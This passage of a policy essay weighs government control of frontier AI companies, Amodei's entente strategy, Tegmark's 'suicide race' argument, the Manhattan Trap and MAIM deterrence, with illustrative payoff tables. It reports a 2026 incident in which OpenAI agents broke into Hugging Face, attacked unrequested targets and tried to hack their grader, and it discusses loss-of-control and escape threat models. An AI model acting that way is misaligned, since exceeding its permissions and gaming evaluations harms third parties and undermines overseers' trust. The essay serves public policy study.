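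Others do recommend state power over private companies. Kokotajlo wants the government to make them slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed federal oversight. The safety case for leaving the companies private resembles Bostrom's case for a licensed corporation, in which the company and the state can restrain each other. Keeping several companies would also avoid MAGIC's single point of failure. The companies have an interest in this conclusion because they would lose their independence in a takeover.

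OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes fairly weak government oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Companies would also have to protect unreleased weights, pay for an annual outside audit and report serious incidents. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had skipped evaluation. Once in place, the framework would override state laws on the same risks.

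Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, went through the plan line by line in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan argues that "mandatory" in the plan means something closer to "advisory". A company that ignored a warning would have to disclose it and might later be liable for severe harm. This could work for many risks, but a court judgment can't undo a catastrophe.

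The deadline could also let models reach the public without a completed evaluation. This could happen to three models if five companies submitted models in the same week and CAISI had staff for only two evaluations at a time, each taking as long as the law allows. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the company proceed automatically. Hiring would also be difficult, because CAISI would compete with frontier companies for the same experts, and a draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year.

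Khan also worries that if Congress cancelled state laws before a federal system was working, companies might go years without working rules from either level of government. There is no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the companies it would be measuring. Khan contrasts OpenAI's plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests.

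Neither kind of release test fully addresses an intelligence explosion, because a company could use a dangerous model for its own research without selling it. OpenAI partly recognizes this and proposes periodic outside assessments of progress towards self-improvement and of powerful systems used internally. The assessors would report to CAISI, but the plan gives CAISI no power to act on their findings.

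### Whether the middle position is stable

Oversight may not stop American AI companies from racing each other. Clearances and better security could protect a company's lead over China, but the company still couldn't use that lead to pause if a domestic rival was close behind. The race with China may also get worse. The Cairo Review argues that as Washington describes frontier AI as more dangerous, Beijing gains more reason to treat American companies as part of a national security project.

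Licensing is the best reply because, if every large training run needs approval, officials can make all the American companies wait at once by withholding it. It also partly answers Aschenbrenner's complaint that regulators are too slow, because Congress would have granted the power before the crisis. But officials would need enough expertise to know when to withhold approval, and CAISI's staffing problem suggests they might not have that expertise. They would also need to want a pause, and Cheng and Katzke doubt they would.

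Informal control also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If an official hints that a company should delay a model and the company obeys, there may be no written order for a court to review or voters to judge. The Defense Production Act can work this way too, because a credible threat to invoke it may be enough to change a company's behaviour, as Rozenshtein observes. If the model later causes harm, the company that built it and the official who approved it can blame each other.

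Congress could reduce this problem by naming the officials in charge, requiring written orders and giving companies a quick way to appeal. But the officials who benefit from informal influence have little reason to ask for such rules, so Congress would have to act before they get used to working without them. Full government ownership wouldn't automatically solve the problem, as the secrecy of the Manhattan Project showed.

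Gradual control may also lead to the takeover it was meant to avoid. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier company, imagines a government that first demands an existing model on its own terms. The model is out of date within months, so officials demand the newest one, and then a version trained not to refuse military requests. The company complies slowly. Three or four senior researchers leave, investors start to worry about political interference, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees the company's debts to prevent a wider financial shock, and asks for board seats in return.

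By then the state controls a company that has fallen behind. In jhallard's story, alignment researchers probably leave first, because the forced retraining affects their work most and many can afford to quit. The pressure could therefore put a competitor in the lead and weaken the safety team at the company that resisted.

The story, which jhallard calls intentionally simplified, assumes one reluctant company and a government willing to keep escalating. Rules that applied equally to every American company would give investors and researchers less reason to leave any one of them for a domestic rival, but would not stop people or money from moving abroad. Cheng and Katzke regard total nationalization as a last resort, but jhallard's scenario shows how a government could reach it through a series of rescues, without ever setting out to own an AI company.

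## October 2024: a coalition of democracies, or a suicide race

Officials who gain control of AI still need to decide what to do with it. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about the diseases AI could cure and the poverty it could end, but one passage explains how democracies might stay ahead through an "entente strategy", a name Amodei took from a forthcoming RAND paper. Within days, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark replied that the strategy would put machines in charge, whichever country won. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

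### The entente strategy

*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes at length Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they preferred the coalition's terms to fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

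Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei would make offers to undecided countries from the start. But the coalition's main adversaries would still face the hardest choice last, after they had fallen behind, so they would have as much reason to race or attack first as they would under Aschenbrenner's plan.

Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also shows a risk, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using American heavy water. A coalition that shares access to a model can withdraw it later, but it can't take back chips or weights.

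In June 2026, Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, and produce drones and cyberdefences together. They would also coordinate drug approvals so new treatments reached patients sooner. Amodei imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, of whom 10 million could work on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons research. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

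This view assumes that a short lead can decide the contest, and not everyone at RAND agrees. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* proposes a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to put AI to use across their economies, rather than a sprint to AGI. If that is right, a coalition has less reason to scale quickly, and Tegmark's warning about reaching AGI becomes less urgent.

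### Why governments might want more than the strategy requires

Governments can carry out the entente strategy without owning an AI company. Customs officials can enforce export controls, armies can buy models, and diplomats can negotiate which countries join. Amodei's coalition would rest on cooperation between sovereign states, and companies would keep building the models, with no joint AGI project like Forethought's.

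But the strategy gives governments several reasons to want more control. An army that relies on AI for its superiority won't want a supplier that can refuse an order or change its terms. Diplomats can't easily promise other countries a share of benefits that belong to shareholders. Chip controls also achieve less if a rival can steal the finished model, which was Aschenbrenner's main argument for bringing in the state. And if Amodei is right that AI decides wars, it is harder to justify letting a private company have final control over it.

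Amodei worries about governments too, writing that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, and suggests that judges or a legal review panel could have an off switch for them. Coalition members would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. These rules could make state control less dangerous, but they wouldn't stop a government from taking over a company it considered essential to winning a war. Amodei also accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures than the testing and licensing he now proposes.

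The magazine Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and gives the American military a dangerous technology. One of Tegmark's readers added that a president who controlled such an AI could decide whether the country remained a democracy. The safeguards Amodei published in 2026 partly address this risk, but they depend on a legislature passing them before the government has the weapons.

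### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark's argument has three premises. First, companies will probably build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, before anyone knows how to control or align it. Second, an AGI that nobody controls will take power from humans by default. Third, if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would lose as badly as everyone else.

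He supports the first premise by arguing that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely started. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He says a company claiming to have a secret one must be lying, because if it lost the race, it would rather its competitors controlled their AGI than see machines take over. That reasoning holds for a company with a complete plan, but one with half a plan might keep it private for ordinary commercial reasons, or because the details would help competitors build more capable systems.

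Readers pointed to several published sketches of plans. One commenter, Noosphere89, proposed training models on large synthetic datasets that demonstrate human values, before the models become capable enough to deceive their trainers. Tegmark answered that the proposal contained no proofs and no numerical bound on the risk. Noosphere89 replied that several imperfect safeguards might be enough without formal proof. So they disagree partly about how much evidence a developer needs before going ahead.

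The second disagreement is about dictatorship. Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei feared permanent authoritarianism more than loss of control, while many safety researchers had it the other way round. Another reader showed how both could agree about the danger of dictatorship itself. A permanent human dictatorship requires humans to stay in control of AI, so

*P*(dictatorship) = *P*(dictatorship if humans keep control) × *P*(humans keep control).

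If both sides put the first term at 60 percent, someone who is 90 percent sure that humans will keep control gets a 54 percent chance of dictatorship and wants democracies to win the race. Someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that humans will keep control gets a 6 percent chance of dictatorship and thinks it hardly matters who wins.

### When racing could still make sense

Tegmark's argument is strongest against people who expect the first AGI to escape control but still want their own country to build it. If they are right about control, winning the race would gain their country nothing, whatever its rival intends. Tegmark says he has never heard a version of the "but China" argument that makes sense if the race is suicidal.

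It is weaker when loss of control is only likely. One reader pointed out that the best American strategy also depends on how bad a Chinese-controlled AGI would be, and on whether China would race if the United States didn't. The table illustrates this with invented values for an American government. AGI controlled by democracies scores 1, AGI controlled by China 0.2, a machine takeover 0, and no AGI in either country 0.8. In this example, the United States wins any race it enters, and the chance of a takeover is the same whoever builds AGI.

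| Chance that AGI escapes control | US races | US stays out, China certainly races | US stays out, China races half the time | US stays out, China does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

If China is certain to race, the United States does better by racing in every row, even at a 90 percent risk of takeover. If China has a 50 percent chance of racing, staying out becomes better once the risk passes about 56 percent. Tegmark's conclusion therefore holds only if takeover is nearly certain or there is a reasonable chance that China would hold back. The comparison also changes if competition causes much of the danger. Suppose a two-country race carries a 90 percent risk, but China working alone and without time pressure would face only a 40 percent risk. Staying out is then worth 0.12, slightly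 more than racing.

Tegmark thinks each government would hold back even without a treaty, because neither wants to lose power to a machine. He says leaders haven't done so yet because a disinformation campaign has convinced them that companies will solve control in time. In a suicide race, anyone who understands the payoffs stops without being forced to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a different comparison, the prisoner's dilemma, in which someone has to enforce cooperation because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

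But this holds only if leaders believe the payoffs are that bad. Another reader objected that a government might accept some risk of takeover to avoid defeat by a rival. It could also regulate consumer AI strictly while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. Each country would then want to inspect the other before stopping, and Tegmark's policy would need the international agreement he hoped to leave until later. Whether China is racing is a separate empirical question.

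### Testing a powerful system in isolation

One reader described a response to Tegmark in which nobody knows how to release AGI safely, but building it is not suicidal. A developer could build a powerful system in a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it is, test different controls, and deploy it only if the controls held. Governments could also use the results to decide what a treaty needs to forbid. The reader noticed that warnings might then backfire. The more dangerous a rival's AGI sounds, the more a government will want its own to study, unless it also believes that the system would escape from the laboratory.

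This response depends on AI systems not escaping the laboratory. Other readers feared that the systems would suddenly gain the ability to escape, and that companies would tighten security only after an incident. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

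These incidents are strong evidence against trusting the isolation that companies used, but they don't show that better isolation is impossible. Some readers suggested running dangerous systems slowly at first, with random noise added to limit their abilities. That makes testing slower and more expensive, so a company in a race will be tempted to skip it.

### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative is to build "tool AI" as fast as possible and hold back AGI. He defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He thinks it could provide almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Armed forces could use it too, since commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons.

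National regulators would decide what qualifies, as they already do for drugs and aircraft. Tegmark notes that a jet engine's risk of failure must be below 0.0001 percent per hour, and a nuclear reactor's risk of a meltdown below 0.0001 percent per year. An AGI company would have to give a comparable guarantee. For the most dangerous systems, the rules would cover development as well as release, as they do for biological research that could start a pandemic. Companies would have a financial reason to solve the control problem, because they couldn't sell AGI until they had. Tegmark thinks the wait would be worth it even if that took another couple of decades. He expects that once the United States and China both had standards, they would coordinate and press other countries to follow.

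The state would gain a veto over development without owning anything, so this is regulation in its strictest form. Since nobody can currently quantify the risk of an AGI takeover reliably, the veto would in practice halt development.

Several readers objected to the name. People usually think of a tool as something that does nothing until they use it, but Tegmark's definition would include an independent agent if someone could control it. One reader complained that the definition amounts to "build AI safely". It is clear for a narrow program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but much less clear for the general assistants that most companies now sell.

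Tool AI can also help people build AGI. Tegmark answered that sensible standards would ban completely unrestricted assistants but allow more limited ones. By January 2026, however, AI was already doing 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A rule that stopped AI from helping to build more capable AI would therefore restrict one of AI's most valuable commercial uses.

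Enforcement would get harder over time, as it would under MAGIC. Another reader expected that small private data centres, and later home computers, would be able to do dangerous training runs within about ten years. Governments might eventually have to confiscate powerful personal computers. Tegmark's waiting period of a couple of decades would last well past that point.

### What Amodei changed between 2024 and 2026

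Amodei first responded to Chinese progress by defending the entente strategy more firmly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important", a remark ChinaTalk quoted when interviewing him. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he wrote much more about what could go wrong, but still considered it impossible to stop the technology. He suggested that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years to build AI more carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay was good in many respects and entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

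The larger change came that September, when Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

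His plan has three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.

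| Question | October 2024 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast should democracies go? | Scale quickly | Slow down enough for safety work to keep up |
| Should China get advanced chips? | No | No |
| When should democracies deal with China? | Once it accepts the coalition's terms | Now, on safety, if they can check compliance |
| Should development stop? | No | No, unless Anthropic comes to believe that safe AI is impossible |
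| Who builds the models? | Private companies | Private companies, with outside evaluators inside them |

Anthropic has kept to the position in the second row in its policy work. It describes two scenarios for 2028 and wants tighter controls on computing power so that democracies can lock in their lead.

Amodei says the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause proposal made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would spend the time on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. But Amodei also wants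 time for the public to debate how society should use AI, and people could have used a pause in 2023 for that too.

If the United States slows down and China doesn't, it can gain only as much time as its lead, as with a full pause. In that case, Amodei's second step can provide an extra year or two only if the lead is at least that long. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 24 months, during which the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, so they gain 12 months for safety work. China might slow somewhat if its companies depend on copying American models, since they would have fewer new ones to copy.

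### Replies to the new position

There is no known formal reply from the Future of Life Institute to the 2026 essays. But in a later post, Tegmark identified a camp that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it considers superintelligence inevitable. Amodei's new position moves away from racing but still treats superintelligence as largely inevitable. His proposed release tests also resemble Tegmark's safety standards, since both men use aviation regulators as a model. Tegmark would go further and refuse permission to build an AGI until its developer could guarantee control.

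Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks Amodei's plan relies too little on China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is close to a cautious version of the entente. One of Tegmark's readers had also suggested, in 2024, trying diplomacy before the entente.

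Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's part in the race. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to adopt them, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify it. Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly.

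Another critic, Karpf (2026), doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should police itself. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the current leaders agreed on a limit, it could also protect them from newcomers, which is one reason to let a public authority set it.

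The two governments whose cooperation matters most were unreceptive at first. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI. Beijing has some reason to read it that way, since Amodei wants to negotiate with China about safety while using export controls to deny it the chips to compete. By November, the White House had agreed to set up an incident hotline with China and had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators in a voluntary accord with AI companies. Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between American companies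 would be legally difficult without the government's support.

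## November 2024 to 2025: warnings of militarization and preemption

On 19 November 2024, a month after Amodei published his essay, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea of racing China. The first of the 32 recommendations it sent Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

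The detailed terms looked more like a huge procurement programme than the original Manhattan Project. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and multiyear authority to hire AI, cloud and data centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies priority. It did not ask the state to take over any company. But it also set no conditions for slowing down once the United States was ahead, which was the part of Aschenbrenner's plan that appealed most to safety researchers. When Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February, politicians of both parties wanted to beat China, and the Trump administration and Congress had little interest in regulating AI.

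Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. Some people who worried about AI risk were appalled. One wrote that they had spent the whole day crying because they thought an arms race was about the least safe way to build AGI. Critics also called the Commission's evidence thin. Others were less hostile. One reader in the effective altruism movement thought that, leaving the risks aside, the government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognized that AGI was possible.

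### The language of national security

In a critique of Aschenbrenner that summer, Oxford researcher Gideon Futerman had warned against this way of talking about AI. He drew on securitization theory, which studies how leaders persuade an audience that something threatens its survival and therefore justifies extraordinary measures. To show that the number of deaths doesn't settle what counts as a security threat, Futerman imagines a coal plant whose smoke kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody expects the neighbouring country to bomb the plant, but it might well bomb a launch site if a missile fired from it killed five.

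Futerman relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who examined ten attempts to deal with possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In each case, some people described the problem as a danger to everyone, which called for restraint, while others described it as a danger to their own nation, which called for getting ahead of rivals. Sears found that great powers tended to fail to deal with the threat when the national framing prevailed. Futerman counted words in *Situational Awareness* and found "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. He thought Aschenbrenner was helping to cause the race he claimed to predict.

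The history also gives a reason to doubt that a government would use its lead to slow down. During the Cold War, American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb project had failed. Security officials can therefore feel that they are in a race when they have no close competitor, and the leaders of a national AI project might feel the same with a two-year lead.

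Word counts can show what a writer emphasizes, but they can't show whether he is wrong about China. If superintelligence would decide wars, security officials may realize that without reading Aschenbrenner, as Herd expects. Futerman accepts that material facts affect how easily people see something as a security issue. He also suggested that AGI might be so expensive that only an alarmed government would fund it, in which case it would arrive much later without the alarm. Private companies have since spent enough to weaken that argument considerably.

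His comparison with the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, is more convincing. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own while the Americans kept theirs. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so an agreement wouldn't have to begin with one side giving up a weapon the other lacked.

### The Manhattan Trap

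Futerman worked with Katzke, who had co-written the forecast of soft nationalization, to develop the point about war. In December 2024, they argued that a government should refuse to race if it believes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They accepted both premises for the sake of argument.

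A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also requires a system that can defeat nuclear weapons. But an American project that could achieve both would threaten the survival of China and Russia. They might strike data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited.

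Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid a Chinese attack, and see a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project this size is hard to conceal. China might also decide not to attack because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Espionage poses a similar problem, because stolen research would erode the American lead, while preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

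The first of these replies is a little too quick, since a government might race in the hope of finishing before its rival realized what was at stake. Katzke and Futerman would answer that construction on this scale would alert the rival, so the first escape depends on the second.

The same premises imply that loss of control is more likely and more damaging. To gain a decisive advantage, a system has to outclass every army and every other AI, which probably means its abilities grew extremely fast. Methods that controlled the previous system may then fail on the next one, and researchers would have almost no time to invent new methods. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower should be more afraid of losing control of it, but they don't estimate the probability of that happening.

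Even a system that stayed under control would give its operators a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. The few people in charge, whether officials or executives, would have a much better chance of succeeding if they attempted a coup. Building the system quickly and in secret would also leave legislators and the public little time to design limits. If a country had an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers, given that it had got past the one before, it would have only about a 51 percent chance of winning the race with its democracy intact.

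### Why they call it a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman describe an AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. Others often compare it to the prisoner's dilemma instead. The table here uses Katzke and Futerman's sample numbers and gives the American score first. In their own table, the two unequal pairs fit their argument only if the column player's score comes first.

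| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the expected payoff to the United States is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent confident that China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections can be far from perfect and still work, because the worse a race would be, the less trust states need to avoid one.

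The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. A president who valued it at 12 would race whatever China did, and the two countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because of the three dangers and because they assume that states want security rather than dominance. A leader who expects to control the system and favors an American-led world could reject both reasons.

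Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of a fatal loss of control, but that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, leaving America dominated or destroyed. A government that cares only about national survival would accept the 10 percent risk. An agreement therefore has to lower the 20 percent risk, and Katzke and Futerman think it could, because inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI by its enormous data centres. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project much harder to spot. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), with the help of a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

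### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) feared the same reaction from rivals but put less weight on trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplied training data, at the time. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they rejected an American Manhattan Project because it assumes that other powers will accept permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, without trying to stop the project.

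"Superintelligence Strategy" predicted that rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and argued that this threat could deter everyone from trying. It called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country acts before its rival's project succeeds, instead of retaliating after a nuclear attack as it would under the Cold War doctrine.

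Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses to a rival state's AI project, in which each step warns the rival that a worse one may follow. A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage the work covertly, perhaps by getting an insider to tamper with the training data or hackers to degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If this failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is a missile strike on the data centre, which they think states would probably never need, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

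To keep this stable, governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and eventually let inspectors check what the data centres were doing. They would also avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that a rival saw it as an escalation. Harris and Harris, by contrast, want to fortify American data centres before pushing towards superintelligence. A country can't fully follow both plans, because the first requires its data centres to stay vulnerable to attack. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* also includes destroying computing power, specifically chips built after a deal.

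### When attacking beats waiting

Suppose the United States can build superintelligence or hold back, and China can wait or attack. Each country values today's balance of power at 1, dominating the other at 1.5, being dominated at 0, and a major war at −1. If China waits, an American project has a 60 percent chance of achieving dominance. An attack has a 10 percent chance of starting a major war and, if it doesn't, a 50 percent chance of stopping the project. These numbers are invented and don't account for loss of control. The American score again comes first.

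| | China waits | China attacks |
|---|---|---|
| US builds | 1.30, 0.40 | 0.94, 0.53 |
| US holds back | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.80 |

If the United States builds, China gets 0.53 by attacking and 0.40 by waiting, so it attacks. If the United States expects this, it holds back, because holding back is worth 1.00 to it and building under attack is worth 0.94. Deterrence works here, but by a thin margin. If American leaders valued dominance at 2 instead of 1.5, building would be worth 1.07 to them even with a Chinese attack, and they would build.

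China's choice depends on three probabilities. Call the project's chance of success *p*, the chance that an attack stops it *q*, and the chance that an attack starts a major war *w*. With the values above, attacking beats waiting when

*w* < *pq* / (2 − *p*(1 − *q*)).

The next table gives the highest risk of war at which an attack is still worthwhile.

| Chance that the attack stops the project | Project has a 30% chance of success | 60% chance | 90% chance |
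|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 8% | 18% | 29% |
| 90% | 14% | 28% | 42% |

A quiet cyberattack that carries little risk of war can make sense even against a project that will probably fail, while a missile strike makes sense only when the project looks likely to succeed and the attacker expects to destroy it. This is a problem for any strategy that uses a lead to pause. A leader that paused for six months on the edge of superintelligence would be most tempting to attack during those months, unless it could convince its rival that the pause was real and would lead to a deal.

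Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think the risk of war would prevent a strike. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a data centre whose work looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again, especially if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because Taiwan makes so many advanced chips.

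The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, domination by a rival is less complete than the 0 in the example implies, and an attack is harder to justify. But governments act on what they believe, so a state that mistakenly fears losing its nuclear deterrent could still be quick to attack.

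### Telling a threat from a cloud service

The first attack table assumes that China knows whether the United States is building superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold doubts this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). With the same numbers, China would attack whenever it was more than about 61 percent sure that the United States was building it. If China attacks when it is 70 percent sure, and its intelligence is as good as it thinks, there is a 30 percent chance that the United States was not building superintelligence.

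Arnold describes how each kind of error might happen. American spies might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and set off a needless conflict. Or they might count chips and data centres accurately but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American officials because it needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Better monitoring would help, but the spies who measure a rival's progress can also steal its research. In the worst case, each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first.

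In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to Arnold and several other critics of MAIM. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had pointed out that a credible threat might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that an intelligence explosion might take days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether one country could pull far ahead when the United States and China were only months apart. They also doubted that a victim could reliably identify the attacker and retaliate.

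Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so the victim need not know who sabotaged it. Their red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on its own. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would give rivals time to act. They also think anyone determined to race would have to spend so much protecting their project that the threat of sabotage would slow them down anyway.

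They don't believe that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because a country might hope to gain far more from superintelligence than from blacking out American cities in peacetime. Autonomous research is also likely to arrive gradually. AI already does most of the programming behind Anthropic's products, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when the remaining human researchers were no longer needed.

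In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see some value in deterrence but expect sabotage to delay AI, not stop it permanently. They also warn that if developers learn to resist hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that the threat of sabotage will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states build a system of inspections. There is no known 2026 revision of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still considered it unclear whether cyberattacks could hold off such projects.

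### What a military owner would change

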